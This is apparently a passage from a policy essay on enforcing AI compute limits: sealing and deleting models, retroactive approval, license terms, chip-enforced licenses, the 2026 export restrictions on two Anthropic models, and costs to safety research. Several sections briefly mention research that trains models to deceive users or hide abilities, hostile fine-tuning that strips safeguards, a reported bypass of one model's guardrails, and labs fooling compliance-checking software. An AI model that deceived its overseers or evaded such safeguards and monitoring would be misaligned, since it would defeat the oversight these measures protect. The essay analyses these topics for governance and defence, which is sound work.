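Sealing a model takes little work and is easy to reverse. The lab encrypts its files while an inspector watches, and the authority keeps the key, so neither can use the model without the other. A stronger version may eventually be possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra processor that would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and encrypt weights before they left it. Only approved devices could decrypt them, so a lab could go on using a sealed model for permitted work without being able to copy it. Nobody has built such a device yet, so for now sealing depends on ordinary encryption and on the lab having declared every copy.

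Custody removes the file from the lab, but if the MIRI draft's technical body kept the models it confiscated, as well as the checkpoints it can request, it would gradually collect the most worrying ones. A single theft could then release them all. A national computing center with good security might be a better custodian, particularly for a government that does not want its rivals' officials to hold its researchers' work.

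Supervised use would let a lab finish a study by sending its test questions to the custodian and getting back scores or answers. Someone could try to copy the model by training another model on its answers, but this takes a great deal of output. The Apertus team used 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate material from its teacher model, and a custodian who kept usage logs could hardly miss use on that scale.

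An authority can also deal with an overrun by making the lab return to an earlier checkpoint. The professor with a cap of 5 × 10^22 FLOP reached it, by the standard formula, after about 2.1 trillion of her 2.4 trillion tokens. She could keep the last checkpoint from before that point and delete the later ones, which would remove only the training she wasn't entitled to. But labs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model toward the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle tends to perform worse than a model that was meant to finish there. The authority could let her start from a slightly earlier checkpoint and use the rest of her allowance to finish the run with those smaller adjustments. Rolling back does little for safety, though, since the rolled-back model would have nearly the same abilities as the one she deleted.

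### Deletion orders in consumer law

American regulators already order companies to delete models. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Everalbum, the developer of a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but it was on by default, and only users in three American states and the European Union could turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

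The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' uploads. The commissioners approved it 4–0. The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

These orders show that a regulator can treat even a harmless model as the proceeds of a violation. But this reasoning fits the professor's case less well, because the authority had approved most of her training, whereas Everalbum's models depended throughout on photos it had no right to use that way. Deleting her whole model would destroy about $150,000 of computing to punish an excess worth $20,000 to $33,000. Deletion makes more sense for a lab that never sought permission, and the most sense when the model is also dangerous.

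The FTC's method of checking compliance is fairly weak. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had to file a compliance report after a year, and that the FTC agreed to publish it at the request of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. Publication is some deterrent to lying, because former employees could contradict a false report. A compute authority could also inspect the lab's storage and backups.

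A deletion order also has to cover models derived from the original, because a lab might delete the original and keep a fine-tuned version or a small model distilled from it. The FTC's wording, which covers models developed from the photos, deals with a similar problem. A compute authority should ask for a list of every model that started from the unauthorized weights or was trained on their output. It should also delay deletion until the lab's right of appeal has expired, since nobody can restore the deleted file if the finding is wrong.

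### Weights that are already public

Deletion achieves much less after a lab has posted the weights, because anyone who downloaded them can run the model offline, and the lab can't switch it off as a company can with a model hosted on its own servers. The repository should remove the page quickly to prevent more downloads, but others may already have uploaded the file elsewhere under a different name. Software that searches for exact copies will miss any copy in which somebody has changed even one weight.

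Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. For those with public weights, their draft relies on its lower compute limit for post-training.

That protection is weak for a small model. Anyone with the professor's 4-billion-parameter model could train it on more than 400 billion further tokens before reaching the Monitored Threshold, which is plenty to teach it a new specialty. After a leak, the authority would do better to focus on finding out what the model can do and warning the people it might endanger. For example, if tests showed the model could find flaws in a particular kind of hospital software, the authority would need to tell the vendor before holding the lab's disciplinary hearing.

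### Findings, methods and accidental discoveries

The lab will also have learned something from the run. A paper on how well a model translates medieval Latin reveals almost nothing dangerous, and suppressing it would waste work that other people could use, so the authority could let the lab publish it with a correction attached. But a paper on a new training method could do more harm than the weights if it explains how to get the same ability with a tenth of the compute, because readers can apply the method to their own models.

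American law offers some precedents for secrecy. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. They also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their inventions. The limits of such powers are unclear. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. An American authority that told a professor not to publish could expect the same challenge.

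Article IX of the MIRI draft requires a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. This would suit a student who changes a few lines of code and finds that her model now needs a quarter of the usual compute. At present she would probably email her whole group. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's incident reporting system and the government's instructions for handling classified information that has ended up on the wrong computer. On that model, she would report the result through a protected channel, her group would list everyone who had seen it, and specialists would move the files to a secure machine.

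But the draft also says these reports go to the technical body's Research Controls division, on which every member government has a representative. A report meant to keep a dangerous shortcut from spreading could therefore reveal it to dozens of governments. The division could reduce this risk by circulating only a notice that a discovery has occurred and limiting the details to a few cleared reviewers.

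### Approval after the fact

The MIRI draft requires a discovered run to halt and allows it to resume only with approval. This is already a kind of retroactive approval, because the lab keeps whatever training it did before the halt. Article IV sets no test or deadline for deciding whether a run may resume. It also does not cover runs that finish before anyone notices, which are likely to be common among runs that take a few weeks.

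A lab that leaves sixteen H100s idle while it waits for a decision loses nearly $10,000 worth of computing a week. An authority could let the lab use the chips for small, permitted work in the meantime.

Some late applications would be unnecessary if the authority had cleared a whole class of work beforehand. Article IV lets the technical body create carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow training above the Strict Threshold under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between the two thresholds. The United States and China can each veto a carve-out. The draft does not specify whether a lab could claim a carve-out after an unauthorized run. A sensible rule would allow this only if the carve-out existed when training began.

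One objection to retroactive approval is that it rewards the breach. If a lab can train first and get the same permission afterwards, applying in advance only slows it down. Honest labs would see rivals publish sooner by training first.

The authority can cancel out the time a lab saves by skipping a license application. Suppose an application ordinarily takes 60 days. If a lab skips it and then reports itself, the authority could seal the model for 60 days, so the lab gains no time over one that applied. If the authority discovers the run itself, the hold has to be longer, because some labs escape detection. To make hiding the run worse on average than reporting it, the hold must exceed 120 days if the chance of detection is 50 percent, or 240 days if it is 25 percent. The lab would also face its fine or other sanction.

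The authority should also grant late approval only to training runs it would have approved beforehand. It should apply the rules in force when training began and test the finished model before deciding. Testing gives it better information than it has for an ordinary application, which comes before the model exists. A lab that falsified its records shouldn't be eligible, even if its model is harmless, because its account of the training is unreliable. The approval should cover only the model. The overrun would stay on the authority's register, so that another would count as a second violation.

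Refusing all late approvals would remove any temptation to train first and seek approval later. But the authority would have to destroy or lock away harmless models whose owners had misread a counting rule, and labs with such models would be less likely to report them.

New rules create a milder version of the same problem, because they turn ordinary work into a violation overnight. When BIS brought remote access to chips under export control in November 2026, some data centers were already serving the companies it meant to restrict. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that these data centers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a license, or they may face restrictions on future exports. A university with a training run under way when a compute limit took effect would deserve a similar grace period, since it, like these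 operators, did nothing wrong by starting before the rule existed.

### Terms for training again

After a violation, the type of license a lab holds determines what it may do next. A *conditional* license remains valid as long as the lab meets stated terms, such as an automatic stop at the cap. A *time-limited* license ends on a fixed date unless the authority renews it, so the lab has to show that it has complied. A *probationary* license lets the lab train under closer checks, with a heavier penalty for a further violation. A *suspended* license allows no covered training until the lab completes certain repairs.

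Texas A&M University was registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to work with select agents, the tightly controlled pathogens mentioned earlier. In 2006 one of its researchers caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, at work, and blood tests suggested that others had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The rules required the university to report both events to the CDC, but it didn't. After a watchdog group obtained records of them in 2007, the CDC suspended all of the university's select-agent research. Texas A&M paid $1 million in 2008 to settle the case and later resumed the research.

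Laboratory infections can happen to careful people, so the failure to report them was the more serious fault. Suspension was a reasonable response because the CDC could no longer rely on what the university told it. But it also stopped the work of groups with no infections. A compute authority could often avoid this by suspending one lab's permission for large runs while the rest of the university kept working. It should suspend the whole university only if the central office that signs the declarations has failed, as it did at Texas A&M.

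The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a different kind of failure at its research reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, which supplies neutrons to visiting scientists. In February 2021, fuel overheated and was damaged during a startup because staff had not properly latched one fuel element into place, and the reactor shut down. In August 2022 the NRC issued a *confirmatory order*, which legally binds a license holder to repairs and reforms it has already agreed to. The NRC approved a restart in March 2023.

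The reactor was therefore out of use for about two years after an accident that nobody intended or hid, and scientists who had no part in it lost their experiments. A shutdown that long is defensible for a reactor because damaged fuel has to be removed before it can run safely. A lab that has miscounted its FLOP has no physical damage to repair, and if the cause was a missing alarm, it could be ready to train again within a week.

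The confirmatory order is still a useful model for a compute authority. The lab knows its own software and can propose realistic repairs, and the order gives the authority something to enforce if the lab loses interest in making them. The professor's order might require the computing center to stop her jobs automatically after 31,000 H100-hours, which is enough for 5 × 10^22 FLOP at 45 percent utilization, the top of the plausible range. If her code runs more slowly, she can ask for more hours and show her token count. The order could end after three accurate declarations. If she applies for renewal on time, her license should continue until the authority decides, so that a backlog there doesn't halt her run.

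Section 104 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors needed to protect public health, safety and national security, and to permit widespread and diverse research. Power companies don't have this protection, but a compute law could extend it to universities by using the same wording. A lab could then object if the authority demanded resident inspectors for a run that posed little hazard. The authority could still act against dangerous runs, just as the NRC kept NIST's reactor closed under the same standard.

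### Licenses built into chips

Enforcing a license currently depends on people, such as cloud company staff who close an account or inspectors who visit a server room. Several researchers have proposed chips that would enforce the license automatically, by slowing down or stopping when their permission ran out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this permission as a finite budget of FLOP. When a chip has used up its budget, an outside authority has to approve more.

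O'Gara and colleagues explain that such a chip would need a license, a meter, and a throttle. The license is a digital message that allows a certain amount of work. The meter counts the work, and the throttle restricts the chip once the count reaches the limit. To prevent forgery, the authority signs each license with a secret code, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public code stored in memory that nobody can alter. Each license also names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice or copy it to another machine.

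One proposal would meter chips by counting clock cycles, because they are easy to count and hard to tamper with. This raises the same problem as measuring a run from chip-hours, since a chip's clock ticks whether or not the chip is doing useful arithmetic. If the authority set the professor's allowance assuming 30 percent utilization and her code achieved 42 percent, she could perform 7 × 10^22 FLOP on a license meant for 5 × 10^22. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double that.

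*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a design from the research organization RAND that slows an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. An 18-day run would then take almost five years. Another design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit, so an owner would have to defeat a great many of them to run the chip without a license. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

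A license that lapses by default also creates risks for compliant labs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that if an attacker destroyed the codes used to issue licenses and there were no backups, every chip that depended on them would stop permanently. An attacker who stole the codes instead could issue himself unlimited licenses. A broken network connection could also prevent renewals, so the paper proposes licenses that last for days and a backup way to deliver them, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. A university would probably want licenses that last for weeks, since its only system administrator may be away.

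None of this is close to use in a university. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a license, which shows that the basic idea works with cooperative buyers, but a regulator needs chips that resist tampering by an owner with physical access. Ansari rates hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licenses as plausible but still without working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years for wide adoption. On that schedule, such chips would not be common before about 2032. Petrie and colleagues propose, more selectively, requiring a current license only for computations above a set size, so a suspended lab could still do its ordinary work.

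Lawmakers have so far concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips and reports of suspected smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Its main provisions do not include licenses that lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 1, 2026, the act was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill. NVIDIA has said that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

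For several years, an authority will have to suspend labs by older methods. Ansari notes that cloud providers can already cut off customers, and often do, but can't shut down machines a lab owns. The authority needs the university's administrators or an inspector to do that.

### Exemptions for two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government quickly restricted two AI models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and soon made exceptions. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version with extra guardrails for the public. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic called such methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

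On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not identify and block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, on June 26, the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure regained access. Fable was still unavailable, although it had stronger guardrails, so the department had evidently judged the users as well as the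 model. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable.

Anthropic agreed to the government's conditions that it look for and report security risks, coordinate with officials on how it released current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. This arrangement works much like a conditional license. Anthropic also added filters to block harmful requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the filters would temporarily send some routine coding tasks to an older model.

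Two weeks is quick for a government license, and the exemption went first to people who could use Mythos to repair important systems. The case is a less encouraging precedent for universities. Anthropic was in regular talks with senior officials throughout, and few professors have that kind of access. A lab studying the model's weaknesses might have had as good a reason to use it as a power company, but might not have counted as an operator of critical infrastructure. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that observers questioned how officials were choosing trusted organizations, after the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners.

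The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Mondaq's analysis, the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, or remote use of one as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada had sued. Without clear rules for a restriction, there are no clear rules for exemptions either, and an excluded lab has no basis for an appeal.

A compute authority could avoid most of these problems by preparing exemptions in advance. It could publish the criteria, vet research groups before they apply and promise to answer urgent requests within a few days. Custodians and cloud providers would also need a way to block one group of users without blocking the rest. Anthropic had no way to do this, so the order's restriction on foreigners, including foreign doctoral students at American universities, also cut off their American colleagues and everyone else.

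## What enforcement does to AI safety research

When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, researchers who study how such models fail lost access along with everyone else. Compute limits could do similar damage to AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or unintended goals. A limit could forbid a training run that a safety project needs, or delay it until the grant runs out. Researchers might also avoid permitted work for fear of breaking a rule, or leave the field or the country. An authority can count the runs it refuses but not the projects that researchers never propose, which may be the larger loss.

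### How much compute safety projects need

Most safety research can start from a model that someone else has trained. *Interpretability* researchers try to work out how a network's internal calculations produce its behavior. They mostly run existing models, though they may also train small auxiliary networks to help read the internal activity. Other groups train a model to deceive its users or hide an ability, to see whether a safety test catches it. Fine-tuning an existing model is usually enough for that.

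Research on pretraining data takes more compute, because finding out what a model would be like without certain documents requires training it again without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They wanted a safeguard that would survive the release of a model's weights, since safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

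The team built a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Its strongest filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining set. A weaker version also discarded them for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens it ran flagged documents through a small classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering.

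On a four-choice test of weapons-related biology, where guessing would score 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 53 percent and the filtered ones 40 to 41 percent. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. A compute authority would still want this kind of protection in any model whose weights might leak.

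The table compares this project's compute with that of two invented examples that use a 70-billion-parameter model. The figures for the attack and the invented examples come from the standard formulas.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the Monitored Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model, by the team's own count | 3.1 × 10^22 | 314% |
| The same run, by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens | 2.3 × 10^22 | 226% |
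| Building and applying the most expensive filter | 2.6 × 10^20 | 2.6% |
| One attack by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.12% |
| Invented: fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model to misbehave, on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.42% |
| Invented: running that model on a billion tokens to study its internal activity | 1.4 × 10^20 | none, since it is not training |

Under the MIRI draft, only the pretraining would need permission. The invented examples are so far below the threshold that a lab could make them much larger without permission. A big interpretability project that trained a thousand auxiliary networks at 10^19 FLOP each might still run into difficulty, for the same reason a large hyperparameter search might.

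The two figures for pretraining differ mainly because the higher one includes recomputation. A lab that applied for the lower figure could therefore appear to have overrun by almost 40 percent.

A smaller run might not have answered the question. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on the public version of the test, and used the rest of their budget for filtering. At the Monitored Threshold, they could have used fewer than half as many tokens, and the unfiltered model would probably have learned less of the biology they wanted to remove. Larger runs matter too, because a filter that works on a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not work on a much larger one. Repeating the experiment with 70 billion parameters and the same number of tokens would take 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP per model, which the draft would allow with approval. Repeating it at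 the full scale of Apertus would be illegal without a special exemption.

The cost already keeps most academics from doing this kind of work. Each run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips, and would cost about $56,000 at the rental price used earlier for the professor's overrun. On a 16-chip university cluster, it would take 41 days. The compute contract for the project's pretraining was worth $476,000, nearly the price of that cluster. The team was also not a typical computer science department, since it came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The expense suggests that only a small share of academic safety work needs runs this large, though one project is not enough to establish that share.

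### What lower limits would catch

Pressure to lower the limits will grow as small models improve. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 openly available language models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that benchmarks can exaggerate such progress because developers may tune their models to the tests. He also estimated the compute needed for several harmful campaigns, including fraud with cloned voices and a network of fake accounts modeled on one from the Brexit debate. Any of them could run on ten older NVIDIA V100 chips, which he says would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

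Puri then estimated the compute for five ordinary workloads, from predicting protein structures to transcribing calls, and concluded that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns did. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop legitimate work.

His figures do not support this for every workload. The fake-account campaign used models with 2 to 30 billion parameters to write 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. He puts a day's transcription for a 20-person call center at no more than 10^14 FLOP. The protein example, the only scientific one, supports a weaker version of his claim. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, so a cap that blocked a large fake-account campaign would also block that study.

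These costs come from running finished models, which the MIRI draft does not limit. To stop the fake accounts, an authority would have to control ordinary use as well as training, with a threshold of around 10^17 FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold. A researcher would then need permission to run a single fine-tuning attack on her own model, and to do most of the interpretability work that the current draft does not restrict. This would harm academic safety research far more than strictly enforcing the existing limits.

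### Pathogen rules and the cost of research

The best evidence on how security rules affect permitted research comes from biology. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States restricted who could possess select agents, required laboratories to register them, and introduced background checks for people who handled them. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official estimate that the new rules would cost each affected institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

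Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for the number of papers per million dollars of research funding:

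| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the control shows what would have happened anyway, the cost of an anthrax paper rose 3.7 times more than it otherwise would have, and the cost of an Ebola paper 1.5 times more. But the field grew, with more papers a year, more institutions taking part, and new scientists arriving, although many of the newcomers did not stay.

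The study cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes after 2001. Government funding for this research rose sharply, and a field may produce fewer papers per dollar for a while after such a rise, particularly if it has to build laboratories first. Morse adds that the researchers did not allow for changes in the type of experiment or the rising cost of laboratory animals. He worked for the CDC and had co-chaired the committee behind the first version of the rules, so he had some reason to defend them, but his objections are sound. The figures are consistent with a substantial burden but do not establish its size.

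The growth in pathogen research may be a poor guide to AI safety research, because the government paid for it. If a compute authority imposed similar costs on academic AI labs without new funding, the number of papers could fall.

According to Morse, over 20 percent of select-agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent had used research money for security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

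Thomas Butler's case was not the only one to worry about. A University of Connecticut graduate student named Foral kept tissue samples containing anthrax after his professor asked him to clear out a freezer. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reports that he thought he was supposed to save what was useful, while the professor assumed he had destroyed everything. Prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession of a select agent, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A student told to clear a lab's storage could just as easily keep a restricted checkpoint, since researchers like to keep anything they might need to repeat an experiment.

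Delay can affect people who have done nothing wrong. An army institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, suspended all its select-agent research after finding problems with its inventory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. The institute had good reason to be careful, because the FBI had named one of its scientists as the main suspect in the anthrax attacks. But most of the people whose experiments stopped had presumably kept accurate records.

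The benefits of the rules are also hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents and none of theft, according to Morse. The rules may have deterred theft, or very few people may have wanted to steal agents in the first place.

### Investigations of scientists with ties to China

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was supposed to counter economic espionage. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that the initiative led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin. The prosecution of Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among those that failed. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the government had found too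 little illegal activity to justify the expense and distress.

At the same time, NIH was asking universities to investigate researchers who might not have disclosed foreign support on their grants. The publicly known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of them concerned China. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group, the 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. They compared this group's output before and after 2018 with that of 78,086 scientists who had worked with other foreign countries but not with China.

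The China group's output of papers fell by 2.1 percent relative to the comparison group, and citations to its papers fell by 10.1 percent. The group was more than 160 times as large as the number of scientists known to be under investigation, so most of those affected had probably never received a letter from NIH. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese partners and had moved to other topics, which made them somewhat less productive. Some also had less funding or fewer Chinese students.

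Chinese COVID-19 restrictions could also have disrupted these collaborations. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH funding and Chinese partners, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of it. However, their design cannot separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative, since both began in the same year. Citations may also have fallen partly because colleagues in China cited these scientists less, rather than because the quality of their work declined.

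The evidence on departures is weaker. Jia and colleagues found only suggestive signs that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely to leave the United States. *Presumed Competent*, citing earlier research, reports that scientists of Chinese origin were less likely to apply for federal grants and that some were considering leaving. People who consider leaving often stay, but scientists who stop applying for grants may do less research whether or not they leave.

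In 2024 the NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. A compute authority could easily repeat the mistake if it treated a foreign name or a Chinese co-author as a sign of proliferation. It would also undermine its own purpose, because it could drive safety researchers and their skills to countries outside the agreement, where the limits do not apply.

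### Comparing the losses

The figures from biomedicine allow a rough comparison of the four kinds of loss. Suppose a country has 100 academic safety projects a year, of which five need runs above the Monitored Threshold. If the authority refuses one of the five and takes 60 days to approve each of the others, the country loses one project to the refusal and the equivalent of about two-thirds of a project to delay. If fear and departures together reduced output across the field by 2.1 percent, as in the NIH case, the country would lose about two more projects. With a 10 percent reduction, it would lose ten.

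An authority that approved nearly every application could still do serious harm through a few badly judged prosecutions, because fear of prosecution can affect all 100 projects, while refusals can affect only five. However, the share of large projects and the refusal rate are guesses, and a lenient authority might frighten hardly anyone, unlike the NIH investigations, which could end a career.

Scher expects criminal penalties to cut effort on banned frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The ban is meant to reduce that work, but some safety research uses the same skills and code. Scher counts researchers as "high-risk" partly because their legitimate work resembles the banned work, and those researchers would have the most reason to change subject.

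### The dispute over a safety exemption

One response is to exempt safety research from the limits. The agreement Scher has in mind would halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, and they might never learn how if the halt also stopped safety research. Enforcement also depends on this research. He suggests that authorities could restrict chips to approved models, and that developers might get models approved by filtering their data, removing dangerous knowledge or training them to refuse forbidden work. None of these methods is reliable yet, and *Deep Ignorance* is the kind of study that could improve one of them.

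The case against exempting safety research is that almost anyone can claim to be doing it. A company could describe a more capable model as a better subject for safety tests, and a front organization could copy its research plan from a respectable paper. Purpose is already hard to judge under the EU's research exemption. Wernick and Meding say that scientists working with companies cannot easily foresee when their research stops being purely scientific.

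Honest safety work can also increase a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues needed an unfiltered model that knew enough biology for the filter to make a difference, so they added scientific text to the last part of its training, partly to raise its score on the weapons-related test. They later released that model alongside the filtered ones. The test's designers chose harmless questions, and the model was weak by current standards, so the risk was probably low. But an inspector who looked only at that run would see a lab training a model to do better on questions about biological weapons.

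In one test, the filter's list of terms caught 98 percent of the documents that experts had marked as relevant to weapons. The team used the list to remove such documents, but someone else could use it to collect them. Many safety methods could be misused in a similar way. Researchers need not stop developing them, but an authority cannot judge a project by its stated purpose alone.

A blanket exemption for safety research would be a mistake. The authority should judge a safety project by its hazard, as it would any other project, but decide faster and charge the lab less for the process. A proliferator who claimed to be doing safety research would then face a prompt inspection, which he would want to avoid.

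### Quicker permission for safety projects

The authority could begin with pre-approved project types, similar to the MIRI draft's carve-outs but with published conditions. For example, one type might cover models of up to 10 billion parameters and 5 × 10^22 FLOP, trained by known methods without added hazardous data, as long as the weights stayed on declared storage until the authority had tested them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would have qualified, but the unfiltered one would have needed individual review because of its extra scientific text. Once one group has trained an unfiltered comparison model, others that use the same data can borrow it instead of repeating the most sensitive run.

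Pathogen regulators learned the value of such categories slowly. According to Morse, a 2005 rule applied the same controls to every select agent, which made research on the less dangerous ones difficult. A 2010 presidential order led to a separate tier with tighter security for the 13 most dangerous. Categories also need their definitions kept up to date, and labs will be tempted to trim or split projects to fit them, so the authority would need to audit a sample of preapproved runs.

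Labs could register their research plans before they start. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, and would also make it harder for a dishonest lab to claim it had misunderstood the rules. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Registration also reveals unpublished ideas to officials, so the authority should keep the plans confidential and ask only for the details it needs to judge the hazard.

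Shared clusters would help academics who cannot afford such runs. A government could rent 128 H100s for a year for about $4 million at the same rental price, enough for around 70 runs the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* if the chips were never idle. Monitoring would be built into the cluster, so individual labs would not have to host inspectors. To protect private details, Scher suggests software that checks the training code and reports only whether it broke a rule, though a lab might find ways to fool it. The main drawback is that everyone would depend on one facility. If it closed over a records problem, as the army institute did, every project on it would stop.

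Fast rulings would cost little compared with the delays they prevent. If the authority received 200 applications a year and each took three days to review, it would need about three full-time reviewers. A lab that had already contracted for 128 H100s and had to wait 60 days would waste about $660,000 worth of computing, more than the whole *Deep Ignorance* contract. The authority could promise an answer within ten working days and treat silence as approval for the pre-approved types. Anything more hazardous should require explicit approval, so that an overloaded office doesn't let a dangerous run through by accident.

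Safety tests look for dangerous abilities, so a lab that faces punishment for finding one has a reason to stop testing. A law could protect a lab that trained within its authorization, discovered an unexpected ability, stopped work and reported the discovery within a few days. The authority could still take custody of the model, but it would not fine the lab or count the discovery against its next application.

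This protection would occasionally cover someone who had wanted the dangerous ability all along and reported it only when they seemed likely to be caught. That is acceptable if the authority has secured the weights. The protection should not cover a lab that copied the model elsewhere before reporting, or one that has reported the same supposedly unexpected ability three times.

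## Three hypothetical cases decided from report to remedy

A safety group, a university consortium and a professor with a corporate partner each break a compute limit in the examples below. All of these labs, people and companies are invented. The following assumptions apply to every case:

- The limits are those of the MIRI draft: runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval, and runs above 10^24 are illegal. National law lets the authority freeze projects, inspect, search and fine.
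- The authority judges intent from evidence and does not presume that every violator wants superintelligence.
- H100s train in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization, and 10^22 FLOP costs $25,000.
- Fines follow the proportions in the American tables, without their dollar limits, and the authority can reduce them.

### A safety group that did not count its restarts

A safety group has approval for 9 × 10^23 FLOP and uses 1.1 × 10^24. The assumptions in this case are:

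- The authorization counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones.
- The group trained on 512 H100s at a national computing center, which had about one hardware failure a day. (The 4,096 chips that trained Apertus failed every few hours, and a smaller cluster should fail less often.)
- The group found the error when it reconciled its records after the run, and reported it three days later. The weights never left the cluster.

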